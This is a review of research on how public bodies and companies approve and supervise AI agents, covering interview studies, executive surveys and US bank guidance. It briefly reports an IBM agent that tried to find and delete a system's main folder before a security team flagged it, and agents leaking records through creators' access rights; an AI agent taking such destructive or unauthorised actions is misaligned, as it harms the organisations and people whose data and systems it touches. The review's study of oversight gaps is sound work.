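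Participants said that council staff were secretly using ChatGPT and sometimes pasting confidential case notes into it. One reported more than a thousand users a month on a council's network. A data protection officer with a veto cannot stop this, because nobody has proposed a project for her to reject. Participants partly blamed official caution, arguing that staff use whatever is available when their organisation takes too long to offer an approved system. One consultant called inertia the biggest risk.

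If true, this would be a serious objection to strict approval. The study reports participants' opinions on the cause but doesn't compare councils with strict and lenient rules. The paper cites a 2025 consultation by the Local Government Association, the councils' representative body, in which only 3 per cent of responding councils completely banned generative AI on their devices, so outright bans can't explain much of the secret use. Participants also blamed poor training, and one said the policy was full of jargon and "buried somewhere".

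Some of the paper's figures also need care. It reports the Association's finding that 95 per cent of councils were using or exploring generative AI, but later cites two participants for the claim that 95 per cent of local staff use AI. The figure for councils is much more plausible, though it includes those only exploring the technology, which is a very low bar.

Participants placed most trust in two documents that councils complete for a project, the data protection impact assessment and the equality impact assessment, but said that councils differ widely in how well they can produce them. One participant cited a government review which found that only 2 per cent of the local public workforce has a background in digital technology or data, compared with 6 per cent across the public sector. Small councils may therefore go through the same approval procedure as large ones with much less understanding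 of what they are approving.

Councils also lack figures for judging whether an approved system still works. Participants said that council discussions rarely mention error rates, complaints, or how much work staff have to redo. Savings are reported in hours, which are hard to turn into a budget. Without a record of how often the office made mistakes before it used a system, a council cannot tell whether the system has improved matters, however much data it collects about it.

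Several participants wanted oversight to continue after launch. "We can't just launch a tool and walk away", said one, who suggested asking a year later whether anything had changed. Lyu and colleagues call this continuous review, but a check after a year is closer to an audit. An agent's model and data may change every week, so such a check would leave long periods without supervision.

In the most concrete incident, which a participant described second-hand, a social worker used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment and found that the summary contained something completely different. The participant thought the wrong care plan might have followed if the social worker had not read the summary. This human check took place during the work, long after anyone had approved the software. One incident cannot show how often social workers miss such errors.

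Lyu and colleagues describe their findings as illustrative, which is fair given the sample. Their study has the advantage of quoting its participants more extensively than the German one. It reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, that many of these problems are older than AI. Councils were underfunded, unevenly skilled and averse to risk before they had chatbots, and a new approval procedure for agents would not change that.

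### What American cities can learn before they buy

The German and British studies give little detail about the documents that reviewers read. In the United States, much of this information comes from the company selling the system. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reports interviews with municipal employees in seven cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves. The employees repeatedly said that AI had to go through all the existing purchasing procedures, which laws, guidelines and local custom had shaped. These procedures also determined who in the city had influence over the purchase. Germany also used existing procedures for a new technology. The U.S. study covers AI in general, not agents specifically.

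In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined one attempt to improve this route. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments formed in 2023, asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also collected 39 completed FactSheets, and two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information). The systems included chatbots for residents and software for reviewing permits, but the study does not consider agents separately.

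Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, ten got the middle one, and seven had a substantive answer. One company had trained its permit software on old project files from municipal permitting departments but didn't say which municipalities. A town with many historic buildings would want to know whether any of those files came from a similar place.

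More than half of the FactSheets contained no performance results (the paper gives the count as 21 in one place and 22 in another). Eighteen of the 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number. Other FactSheets gave a number that nobody could interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the vendors reported a test on publicly available data, so buyers could not repeat a vendor's test or compare two products.

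The interviews help explain these gaps. Vendors saw the FactSheet partly as advertising, because the Coalition publishes many of them in a searchable register. They also feared that competitors would read their answers, since American freedom of information laws can make documents held by government public. Some did not know the answers, because a company that builds its product on GPT-4, for example, has no access to the data OpenAI trained it on. Asking the same questions more often would change little of this.

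The study suggests that an AI agent's approval may be weak on the day someone signs it, before any model or tool has changed. If a city never learned how accurate the permit software was at launch, it has no baseline for detecting a decline.

However, the scores measure only the documents, and a reviewer may learn more elsewhere. Both vendors and officials described the FactSheet as a way to start a conversation, and one official said a vendor had answered openly because it trusted the agency. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using it as a starting point and testing systems in other ways. They had volunteered in the Coalition's meetings and worked with its leadership, which gave them access but also some interest in presenting the FactSheet as useful, so their criticism of it is more convincing. The two American studies are not fully independent of each other, because Nari Johnson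 worked on both.

### Strategies and controls in 36 countries

Interviews with a few dozen people cannot show how common these problems are internationally. The OECD surveyed its members' governments about the controls they had in place in 2023 and 2024 for AI in general, and 36 countries answered. Germany and the United States did not take part, so the survey cannot confirm what interviewees in either country said.

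Almost every country (33) had a strategy for AI in government, and 30 had an institution responsible for governing it. Far fewer reported controls on individual systems. Fourteen (39 per cent) required a risk assessment before launch, 12 (33 per cent) had internal review committees, and 11 (31 per cent) audited systems after launch. The OECD suggests that assessments before launch may be more common because they fit into existing approval and purchasing procedures, much as Schmitz and colleagues found.

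The totals hide how the controls combine. The OECD lists each country's answers, which makes it possible to count the combinations:

| Controls that the country reported | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before launch and audits afterwards | 7 |
| Risk assessment before launch only | 7 |
| Audits afterwards only | 4 |
| Neither | 18 |

Only seven of the 36 countries, including Canada, Estonia and Japan, reported checking AI before launch but not auditing it later. Eighteen reported neither. In those countries, the main problem is apparently that the central government had not established AI-specific controls, rather than that it relied too much on a single approval.

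The survey probably overstates the lack of controls. It covered only central government controls specific to AI, so a country could answer no even if its data protection officers reviewed every project. The United Kingdom, for example, reported audits and review committees but no risk assessment before launch, although British councils told Lyu and colleagues about the assessments they routinely complete. On the other hand, governments reported on themselves, and some may have counted controls they had only planned. Türkiye is listed among the countries with audits, but the OECD describes its programme as aiming to establish an auditing mechanism.

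Even the 11 countries with audits may not supervise AI while it runs. The OECD treats ongoing monitoring as a separate need from audits, for detecting changes in data, behaviour or performance. Its table of controls has no column for monitoring, so the survey doesn't show how many governments do it.

### Officials whose agencies already use agents

Interviews with officials who now run agents would make the forecasts from early 2025 easier to judge, but the nearest evidence comes from surveys of American federal agencies, which collect short answers and offer little explanation. MeriTalk's *Agentic AI Is Moving Into Federal Workflows, but Readiness Gaps Remain* describes a survey of 100 federal IT decision-makers that the government technology outlet conducted with the consultancy ICF. Of those surveyed, 45 per cent said their organisation used agents in at least one production or operational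 workflow. Only 10 per cent considered agents operationally relevant to their organisation today, so many of these uses must be small.

Ninety-four per cent of respondents said they were prepared for security and oversight, but only 35 per cent had defined rules for when a person must review an agent's work or take over a case. Similarly, 92 per cent felt prepared on governance, but only 34 per cent had settled who had authority to decide and who was accountable. If these percentages refer to all 100 respondents, at least ten of the 45 whose organisations already use agents lack rules on human review. The true number is probably higher, because this minimum assumes that everyone with such rules already uses agents.

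The survey also supports what the German officials said about coordination. The most common obstacle, named by 42 per cent, was being unable to align internal teams, and 52 per cent wanted better coordination among departments including IT, cybersecurity, legal affairs and purchasing. But the respondents were IT leaders and, like the project staff in Germany, would be likely to see other departments as the obstacle. ICF may also benefit from the conclusion that agencies need to redesign their work, since consultancies sell advice on how to do it.

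Another survey found much lower use of agents. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) cites a poll sponsored by the software company ServiceNow, in which 15 per cent of federal technology executives had implemented agents and 53 per cent were exploring or piloting them. The two surveys may have defined agents differently, questioned different people or taken place at different times. Because their estimates range from 15 to 45 per cent, the number of agencies with practical experience of supervising agents is uncertain.

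ExecutiveGov also reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses agents in its virtual contact centre to help collect patient information, and that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, uses them in three offices to process customer requests. An executive at Salesforce, which supplies the IRS's software, said the agents would not pay out money or make final decisions. Knowing that limit helps a reviewer at launch. Interviews with IRS officials could establish who checks that the agents stay within it, how often, and what happens when a case does not fit.

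## What have interviews in companies found?

Schmitz and colleagues had to ask German officials for predictions about agents, but researchers who study companies can interview people whose agents are already in use. Most of these people are developers, who know the technical problems well but see approval mainly as something they have to obtain.

### What companies let agents do

For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies about using language models to develop software. They rated each company's maturity from 0 to 5 according to the most advanced practice in its normal work, not counting experiments.

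| Level | What it means | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees use language models on their own initiative | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides assistants, for example to write or explain code | 7 |
| 2 | Agents carry out specific, limited tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Several agents divide up the work under a person's direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents produce complete software from a general description | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rewrite software by themselves | 0 |

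Only five of the 12 companies had given agents regular tasks of their own. At Level 2, these tasks included reviewing code, writing documentation and analysing logs, and a person, a test or some other safeguard checked the results before anyone used them. Four companies had tried more advanced agents without making them part of normal work. The levels are approximate because four large companies each had only one participant, who may not have known what other departments were doing.

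Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, looked at a wider range of agents, including ones for insurance, customer service and personnel departments. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main survey results come from the 86 respondents whose agent was in production or in a pilot, though many skipped some questions. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68 per cent said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had set the order of the tasks in advance. One agent used in insurance, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order, and has some freedom only within each task.

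A permit agent that takes 12 actions and sends its own letters would be more independent than most of these systems. The survey is about a year old, and companies may have loosened the limits as models improved. Still, it suggests that many companies avoided the hardest oversight problems by not building agents that cause them.

### What worried IBM's developers

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM about how they deal with risk. The developers came from different product teams, and all had worked on reducing risks in an agent. Before the interview, each filled in a questionnaire, choosing the three of eight principles (such as privacy, fairness and accountability) that most concerned them for their product and rating how relevant the associated risks were. During the interview, which lasted about an hour, they ranked five of the relevant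 risks and explained the order.

Each developer then drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk that their team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. For the permit agent, the risk might be a letter with wrong advice. An outdated zoning plan could cause this error, and checking the plan's date could prevent it. A resident might then build a garage that she has to tear down, and the office could limit that damage by confirming its advice before construction starts. Developers have to name a specific measure for each cause and consequence, so the diagram yields more detail than a general question about safety.

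Nineteen of the 35 developers worried about inaccuracy, the most common concern, because one mistake can lead to others over a long task. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody can explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of personal data or company secrets. Eight worried that it was unclear who is accountable for an agent's actions. One of them worked on an agent built from different teams' parts, which made it hard to tell whose part had failed. The developers also disagreed about how responsible users are. One thought that an office worker is to blame if the agent she uses doesn't work, while another thought that nobody should lose a job over an agent's mistake.

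These numbers count the developers who brought up a subject, so they do not mean that the other 27 thought accountability was clear. The three principles each developer had chosen also guided the conversation. The counts are better evidence that a concern exists across teams than of how common it is.

Fifteen developers described risks as someone else's responsibility, either because another team had built the part in question or because they saw the risks as outside their job. "I'm the tech guy", said one, who left regulation to the rest of the organisation. One team depended on a tool with a security flaw and had to work around it because the tool's owners did not consider the repair urgent. This gap differs from the one the German officials described between builders and reviewers, and a joint meeting with the data protection officer would not close it.

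Nine developers said agents were too new for the organisation to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities, and one spoke of "zero resources available". However, IBM had an AI ethics board and AI governance software. Lee and colleagues did not assess how well these covered agents, so it is unclear whether guidance was missing or had not reached the developers.

Developers complained most often about the engineering work of reducing risk, which 22 of them mentioned. Each control makes the agent more complicated, and someone has to maintain the control as new kinds of attack appear. Twelve said that controls could make the agent perform worse, ten that they competed with other business priorities, and nine that there was too little time. However, eleven developers gave a risk higher priority because ignoring it could lead to fines or lawsuits, which fits the German finding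 that oversight was firmest where the law required it.

### Controls that make agents less autonomous

The developers reduced risk mainly by restricting what their agents could do. Fifteen made an agent less adaptable, for example by fixing its steps or the form of its answers. Eight limited its tools, seven required a person to confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier problems. One agent had to ask before it ran a function that deletes policies. Another was not allowed to combine a confidential sales database with Google Search. This restriction is a simple version of the rules about whole sequences of actions that Kaptein and colleagues propose.

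One developer had replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries. The agent could handle more kinds of request, but its results were harder to repeat, and it now follows a predefined workflow. Lee and colleagues see this as the central tension in their interviews. Companies add autonomy to make a product more useful, this creates new risks, and developers then reduce those risks by removing some of the autonomy.

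Pan and colleagues also found teams in other companies deliberately limiting what their agents could do in order to keep control. They describe agents that can only read data, work in a separate test environment, or have the same access rights as the employee using them. This agreement matters because the IBM interviews cover only one company, whose corporate clients may be unusually cautious.

This partly helps organisations that have to approve agents. With a free choice of tools, the permit agent had about 244 million possible sequences. If the developers fix nine of its 12 steps and leave a choice of two tools at each of the other three, there are 2³ = 8 sequences. A reviewer can try all eight, although the content of each letter can still vary. The usual approval at launch then covers much more of what the agent will do.

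However, restrictions make agents less useful, so the people affected have a reason to relax the restrictions later. One developer said, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". The interviews cover a single point in time, so they cannot show how long the limits last. An approval that relies on a fixed workflow should probably state that removing the workflow requires a new review.

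### Why companies struggle to certify agents

A developer can restrict an agent without knowing whether the restriction is enough. Ten of the IBM developers had no reliable way to assess the risks. One was working on an agent for legal and compliance questions, where it was almost impossible to say which answers were correct. Others could not get enough realistic examples from clients.

Thirteen interviewees said that mature controls did not yet exist, and 17 said that the available ones behaved inconsistently. Developers often use a second language model to check the first, but it can make the same kinds of mistake. One interviewee said, "You are introducing another point of failure." This is a fair objection to relying on a model as the only check, though two imperfect checks can catch more errors than one if they tend to fail on different cases.

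Pan and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 teams they interviewed had no curated set of test tasks with expected results. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring the running system, and comparing two versions of the agent with real users. For some tasks, the correct answer becomes known only much later. For example, a mistake by an AI agent that handles insurance may show up as a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment.

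The problem is most serious where a company has to qualify a tool, which means documenting evidence that it is fit for safety work. One safety-regulated company in *Agentic AI in Industry* built a group of agents to assess risks. The agents broke down scenarios in which a product malfunctions, rated the severity of each, and produced a table of safety requirements. A person judged only the final result, to avoid biasing the earlier steps.

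The company could not use the table of requirements for safety work, because that would have required documenting the limits of the agents' behaviour. The participant explained that engineers need to know a tool's bugs and weaknesses before they can use it. With an ordinary program, they can list the known faults and work around them. The agents may answer the same question differently each time, so engineers cannot rely on a list from last month's tests to predict what they will do next. Further tests would find more errors, but they could not establish that the table reflects what the regulations intend.

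Very strict targets make testing even less useful. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with a software architect in the car industry whose target for driver assistance systems is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, roughly 34,000 years for a single system. They therefore have to rely on evidence about how they designed the system and what surrounds it. The architect said adequate methods for this did not yet exist for AI.

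An office agent doesn't need a failure rate nearly that low. But the example shows that an approval can stall even when the reviewers are quick and cooperative, because nobody can produce the evidence they need.

### The limits of human review

Companies still relied on people to check the agents' work because no automatic check was good enough. All four Level 2 companies required a person to verify it, and one safety-regulated company required two people for each code review. A person who knows the product can notice when a program passes every test but does something nobody asked for.

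Human review is hard to scale, though, because agents produce work faster than people can read it. Suppose a developer needs five hours to write a change and a colleague needs one hour to review it. If an agent cuts the writing to half an hour, the work per change falls from six hours to one and a half, so the same team can make four times as many changes. It then spends two thirds of its time on review, up from one sixth. If each change needs two reviewers, review takes up four fifths of the time, and the team can make only 2.8 times as many changes.

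Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering (SE) at 12 organisations. They found that as code became easier to write, more of the work moved to reviewing code and evaluating how agents behave. They also describe a "comprehension debt", which builds up when a team adds code faster than its members can understand it. In a follow-up survey of 80 people who build such agents, between 71 and 95 per cent agreed with each of five statements about how their work was changing. This support is weaker than it seems, because the researchers asked respondents whether they agreed with prewritten statements, which tends to encourage agreement. They also recruited 55 of the 80 through Prolific, a website where people are paid to answer surveys.

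Their interviewees also struggled with providers' updates to the underlying models. One team in Pan and colleagues' study ran older models alongside new ones, because upgrades can break an agent adjusted to a particular model. A company in *Agentic AI in Industry* ran models on its own servers, partly to control their versions, although its models were less capable than the large commercial ones. It needed old versions to reproduce earlier results, so it would want any outside supplier to guarantee by contract that old versions stay available.

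### How governance varies

Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in industries including telecommunications, defence, banking and software services, and in government. They argue against ranking organisations on a single scale like the one in *Agentic AI in Industry*. Their "health check" has eight dimensions, each with five levels. The dimensions include how much authority an organisation gives its AI, how it checks the results, how it protects data and how people supervise the system. A higher level is not necessarily better, because an organisation that lets AI do very little may not need elaborate controls.

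Governance, meaning the rules on who may use AI and for what, varied most. A bank required a person in the loop for every AI system and enforced the rule, which put it at level 4. Most software service companies were at level 2 or 3, with guidelines or documented policies but no automatic enforcement. At a national government body, about 94 per cent of staff used generative AI daily while officials were still writing the policies. The interviewee compared the situation to the "wild west", but his team had built its system so that the language model never received raw personal data, a strong control that a review of the written policies alone would have missed.

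The researchers attribute much of this variation to regulation. Banks, car makers and defence companies get many of their rules from outside, while software service companies have to write their own. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's concept of coercive pressure better than the idea that organisations simply copy each other.

Bosch and colleagues also propose an "alignment hypothesis" that organisations run into trouble when an AI's authority does not match the controls around it. Too much authority creates risk, and too many controls create "unnecessary friction". They give the bank as a partial example of friction, because it had strong controls but used AI only to assist staff. The interviewee admitted that this slowed things down, but said it was a deliberate choice to lower risk. The hypothesis is plausible, but the study did not measure incidents or productivity, so it cannot show that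 better-matched organisations do better.

In one of these interviews, a consultant described how engineers bypassed review by extending the autonomy of a $5 million underwater vehicle without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later trial, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and its emergency stop activated. The consultant blamed the skipped tests, not the autonomy. An underwater vehicle is very different from an office agent, but the incident shows that a team may skip a review even when it made the change itself.

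The health check study and *Agentic AI in Industry* are not fully independent. Bosch and Olsson worked on both, and the same partnership of Swedish companies and universities supported them. Their agreement that governance and human review lag behind the use of AI is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

### Surveys of executives

Surveys cover far more companies than interviews do, but they record only a few answers about governance from each. For its 2026 report *State of AI in the Enterprise*, the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries who were directly involved in their organisation's AI programme. Of these, 21 per cent said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear limits on agents' decisions, real-time monitoring and complete records of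 agents' actions.

With so many respondents, random error is only about ±1.4 percentage points. The word "mature" is a bigger problem, because Deloitte's summary does not give the wording of the question, and one executive may think of a written policy while another expects live monitoring. Wording can make a large difference, as in MeriTalk's survey of American federal agencies, where far more respondents felt prepared than had defined any rules. Deloitte also sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits from a low score. The figure is reasonable evidence that many executives are dissatisfied with their own arrangements, but it doesn't show what is missing from them.

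*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) reports a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance about what they would need to trust agents. About 80 per cent rated automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy as critical or highly critical, and 76 per cent said the same of audit trails. For human oversight of important decisions, the paper gives only the share who chose "highly critical", 40 per cent, so this figure can't be compared directly with the other two. The survey did not ask executives to pay for any safeguard, so they could rate all of them critical. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and the paper does not explain how they recruited the executives or worded the questions.

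### The missing reviewers

Elsayed and Jones also interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts in companies that were expanding their use of agents. Of these studies, this one comes closest to interviewing the people who do the reviewing. The researchers thank Credo AI's governance experts in the acknowledgements, so some of the ten may have been their colleagues.

These interviewees raised a problem that the developers hardly mentioned. An agent usually runs with the access rights of the person who created it. One governance professional in healthcare described a colleague with access to patient records who builds an agent and shares it with someone who lacks that access. That person can then get the records by asking the agent. Each employee's access rights are correct, so a security review that checks only employees would find nothing wrong.

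Almost all of the same interviewees wanted a register of agents first, showing who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is still active. Some companies have thousands of agents, because employees without technical training can now build them in simple visual tools. Nobody can approve or audit an agent they don't know exists. British councils had a similar problem with staff who secretly used ChatGPT.

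Governance staff wanted to keep approval rather than replace it with monitoring. They asked for better documents before launch, such as a standard card listing an agent's tools, access rights and degree of autonomy. They also wanted records of the agent's decisions while it runs and a way to switch it off. Ten interviews are too few to show what reviewers in general want, but they are evidence against the idea that compliance staff simply defend a single sign-off.

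Other studies include few or no such people. Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that they heard too little from compliance, legal and operations staff. The 18 practitioners who assessed a monitoring method for *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) included four enterprise architects and six consultants, but only one security expert and nobody from compliance or audit. The IBM study interviewed only developers.

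The interviews leave out what reviewers accept as evidence, which projects they reject, and whether auditors use the records that developers keep for them. A developer who considers regulation someone else's job can't answer these questions. Complaints about delay are also hard to judge, because the interviews rarely include the person who asked for extra information and could explain why.

*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) offers a small counterexample to the adversarial relations in Germany. It combines interviews with eight AI experts and the diaries of two engineers who built a customer service chatbot. Technical, product and compliance staff negotiated the requirements as the work went on, instead of fixing them at the start. The study covers chatbots and other AI applications. Its experts were data scientists,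 engineers and product managers, so it too reflects the builders' view of compliance.

### Complaints that companies and public bodies share

Staff in both government and companies complain that they lack guidance written for AI and that it is unclear who is responsible when a system involves several teams. Both sectors also lack figures for judging whether a system works. British councils rarely discussed error rates, and only 39 per cent of respondents in Pan and colleagues' survey had compared their agent with the software or people that previously did the job.

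Other complaints are specific to companies, where developers weigh controls against product features, release dates and what clients will pay for. The German officials described vetoes and projects that teams had shrunk before any review, while the IBM developers more often described controls that nobody had the time or money to build. Both lead to smaller projects, but an official may remove a function because a reviewer might object to it, whereas a developer may leave out a safeguard because no one insists on it.

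Bosch and colleagues also note that fairness and bias did not come up as main concerns in their interviews. Lee and colleagues found that developers paid less attention to harms outside the product, such as job losses and threats to privacy. A public body that copies a company's controls may therefore get a reliable agent without anyone having checked whether it treats similar residents alike.

### Is approval the bottleneck?

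In Pan and colleagues' survey, 29 respondents with deployed agents ranked their biggest challenges. Eleven put technical performance, which includes reliability, first, while five chose compliance and one chose governance. This suggests that separate compliance offices are not the main obstacle for these developers, although Schmitz and colleagues stress the burden of communicating with such offices.

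The survey covers only agents that had reached production or a pilot, so it leaves out projects that a compliance office stopped before then. The sample is also small. Compliance and governance together make up six of 29 answers, or 21 per cent, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 40 per cent. The result contradicts the claim that approval is the main difficulty for agents that reach production or a pilot, but it gives little indication of how many never get that far.

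The interviews in the same study add some evidence that reviews shape agents even when they don't stop them. Five of the 20 teams said that connecting an agent to older systems with existing security and compliance requirements had limited what it could do or where they could use it. The German officials similarly described projects that shrank on the way to approval. Such limits aren't necessarily bad. At IBM, a cybersecurity team flagged an agent that was trying to find and delete a system's main folder, which is the kind of thing a separate security office should catch.

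Approval is slow partly because agents are unreliable. In the safety-regulated company, a compliance rule held up the agents because no one could document how they would behave. Merging the compliance offices or holding more meetings would not have produced that evidence. Most of the uses that companies reported in *Agentic AI in Industry* were close to programming, where automated tests can catch some errors. A building office could similarly test agents on old permit cases, which would give its reviewers results to assess before approval.

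To find out how often approval itself is the obstacle, researchers would need companies' records of the projects they delayed or rejected, with the reasons and the time each review took. None of these studies collected such records.

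## Do laws and supervisors require a check before launch or supervision afterwards?

Most rules that could apply to an agent require work both before launch and during use. They usually describe the work before launch in more detail, and they vary widely in whether anyone can enforce them. An organisation that wants to change how it approves agents needs to know which of its current reviews the law requires. Schmitz and colleagues found firm oversight in German agencies mainly where there was a legal mandate, but a mandate to review something can leave open when the review happens or which office does it.

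### Model validation in American banks

American bank supervisors set out how to check models long before banks used AI agents. Their main text was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default.

Validation meant checking that a model worked as intended and suited its use, and it had three parts. For a credit model, validators asked whether its theory and data made sense (conceptual soundness), tracked whether it still performed as customers and markets changed (ongoing monitoring), and compared its predictions with actual defaults (outcomes analysis). Much of this work can only happen after launch. Banks were also supposed to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes.

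The supervisors wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. They thought the incentive was stronger when the critics were separate from the developers. They also warned that a model's users make poor critics because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The same would apply to a building department whose backlog shrinks after it starts using the permit agent.

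SR 11-7 was formally non-binding, but it repeatedly referred to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it. Only the capital rules for certain large banks, which the guidance mentions in a footnote, explicitly required validation.

The supervisors' guidance was a poor fit for agents. The risk managers' association GARP (2026) argues that its validation methods suit models whose behaviour stays stable between reviews, and that banks also need more continuous monitoring and controls on use. The guidance also defined a model as having quantitative output, so an agent that estimates a credit score would have qualified, while one that answers a customer's letter arguably would not. For methods outside the definition, the supervisors asked only for "a rigorous control process".

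### The 2026 replacement leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. Validation still generally comes before a model's first use. A bank that urgently needs a model sooner can limit its use or monitor it more closely until validation is complete. Monitoring continues after approval, and a bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis.

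The revised guidance on model risk management is looser about timing and organisation than the 2011 text. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it sets no validation schedule, whereas the 2011 text called for a yearly review. How often a bank validates a model now depends on factors such as how often the model changes. The supervisors also write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". Reviewers still need enough independence to be objective, but the text does not require a separate validation department.

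The guidance is expected to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it, but the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". That is an awkward reason, since systems that change quickly have a greater need for rules about change than stable ones do. But guidance written for credit models might have pushed banks towards tests that are of little use for agents.

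Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. A bank therefore still has to decide who may approve an agent, what limits apply and how to monitor it, but it has no official list of steps to follow.

When they issued SR 26-2, the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request would gather comments but impose no rules. It was still only planned on 12 June, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The law firm Steptoe's mid-November survey of the regulatory background, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), does not mention the request, so the agencies had probably not issued it by then.

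The FDIC has published a request of its own, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it covers the agency's examinations of banks' IT in general. In it, the FDIC mentions agents as one of several emerging technologies and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments.

### What bank examiners ask about agents

Supervisors have moved faster than their published guidance. By June, anonymous sources had told Reuters that examiners were asking about human oversight and "kill switches". In October, three sources said examiners wanted to know whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. Two of them said the questions covered the limits on agents, how banks monitor and approve their actions, whether banks can audit their decisions, and how to shut them down, according to the Reuters report *Banking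 watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Most of these questions concern supervision after launch.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) published an AI supervisory framework for its examiners. The framework creates no new requirements. Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A simple program that can start payments may therefore deserve more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, examiners may also consider whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data are and whether the bank can trace the output.

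The OCC comes close to describing an approval with set limits. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's passages about an agent's purpose. Before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank "may document" what an agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review its work. An agent approved for internal research may need another review before it deals with customers. The bank can treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

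For the permit agent, that would make a correct letter about a fence a failure if the town had approved it only for garages.

The framework also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or its behaviour changes with updates and new instructions. Steptoe infers from the risk grading that giving an agent more authority or more customer data can materially change its risk even when the underlying model stays the same.

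The framework uses permissive language throughout ("may", "could"), and the OCC tells examiners that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. It probably affects banks mainly through examinations, because a bank that cannot answer an examiner's questions about an agent will find it hard to show that it manages the risk.

Banks may also buy agents from outside companies. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes a proposal to replace the agencies' 2023 guidance on suppliers. Banks would match their checks and ongoing monitoring to each supplier's risk. Here too, departing from the guidance would not by itself lead to supervisory action.

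### Credit law applies to each decision

Some binding laws apply to AI agents without mentioning them. An American lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and under Regulation B these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". This duty arises with every refusal, so approval at launch cannot satisfy it.

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual checks had taken several days. Internal auditors and staff watching the live system then found problems that attack testing had missed. The agents were still retrieving an old policy, so they demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The agents' tool calls were logged, but nobody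 could match the logs to individual cases.

An auditor who asked only whether the system kept logs would have been satisfied. The evidence comes from a single project and from the people who deployed the system, but the fault is easy to understand. A record of 4,800 actions a day doesn't help a refused applicant if no one can find the 12 that concern her.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Most duties in the AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for judging creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The permit agent would probably not be high-risk, because a garage permit is not a public benefit. The main duty would be to make clear to residents that they are dealing with AI. An agent that assessed claims for housing benefit would normally be high-risk.

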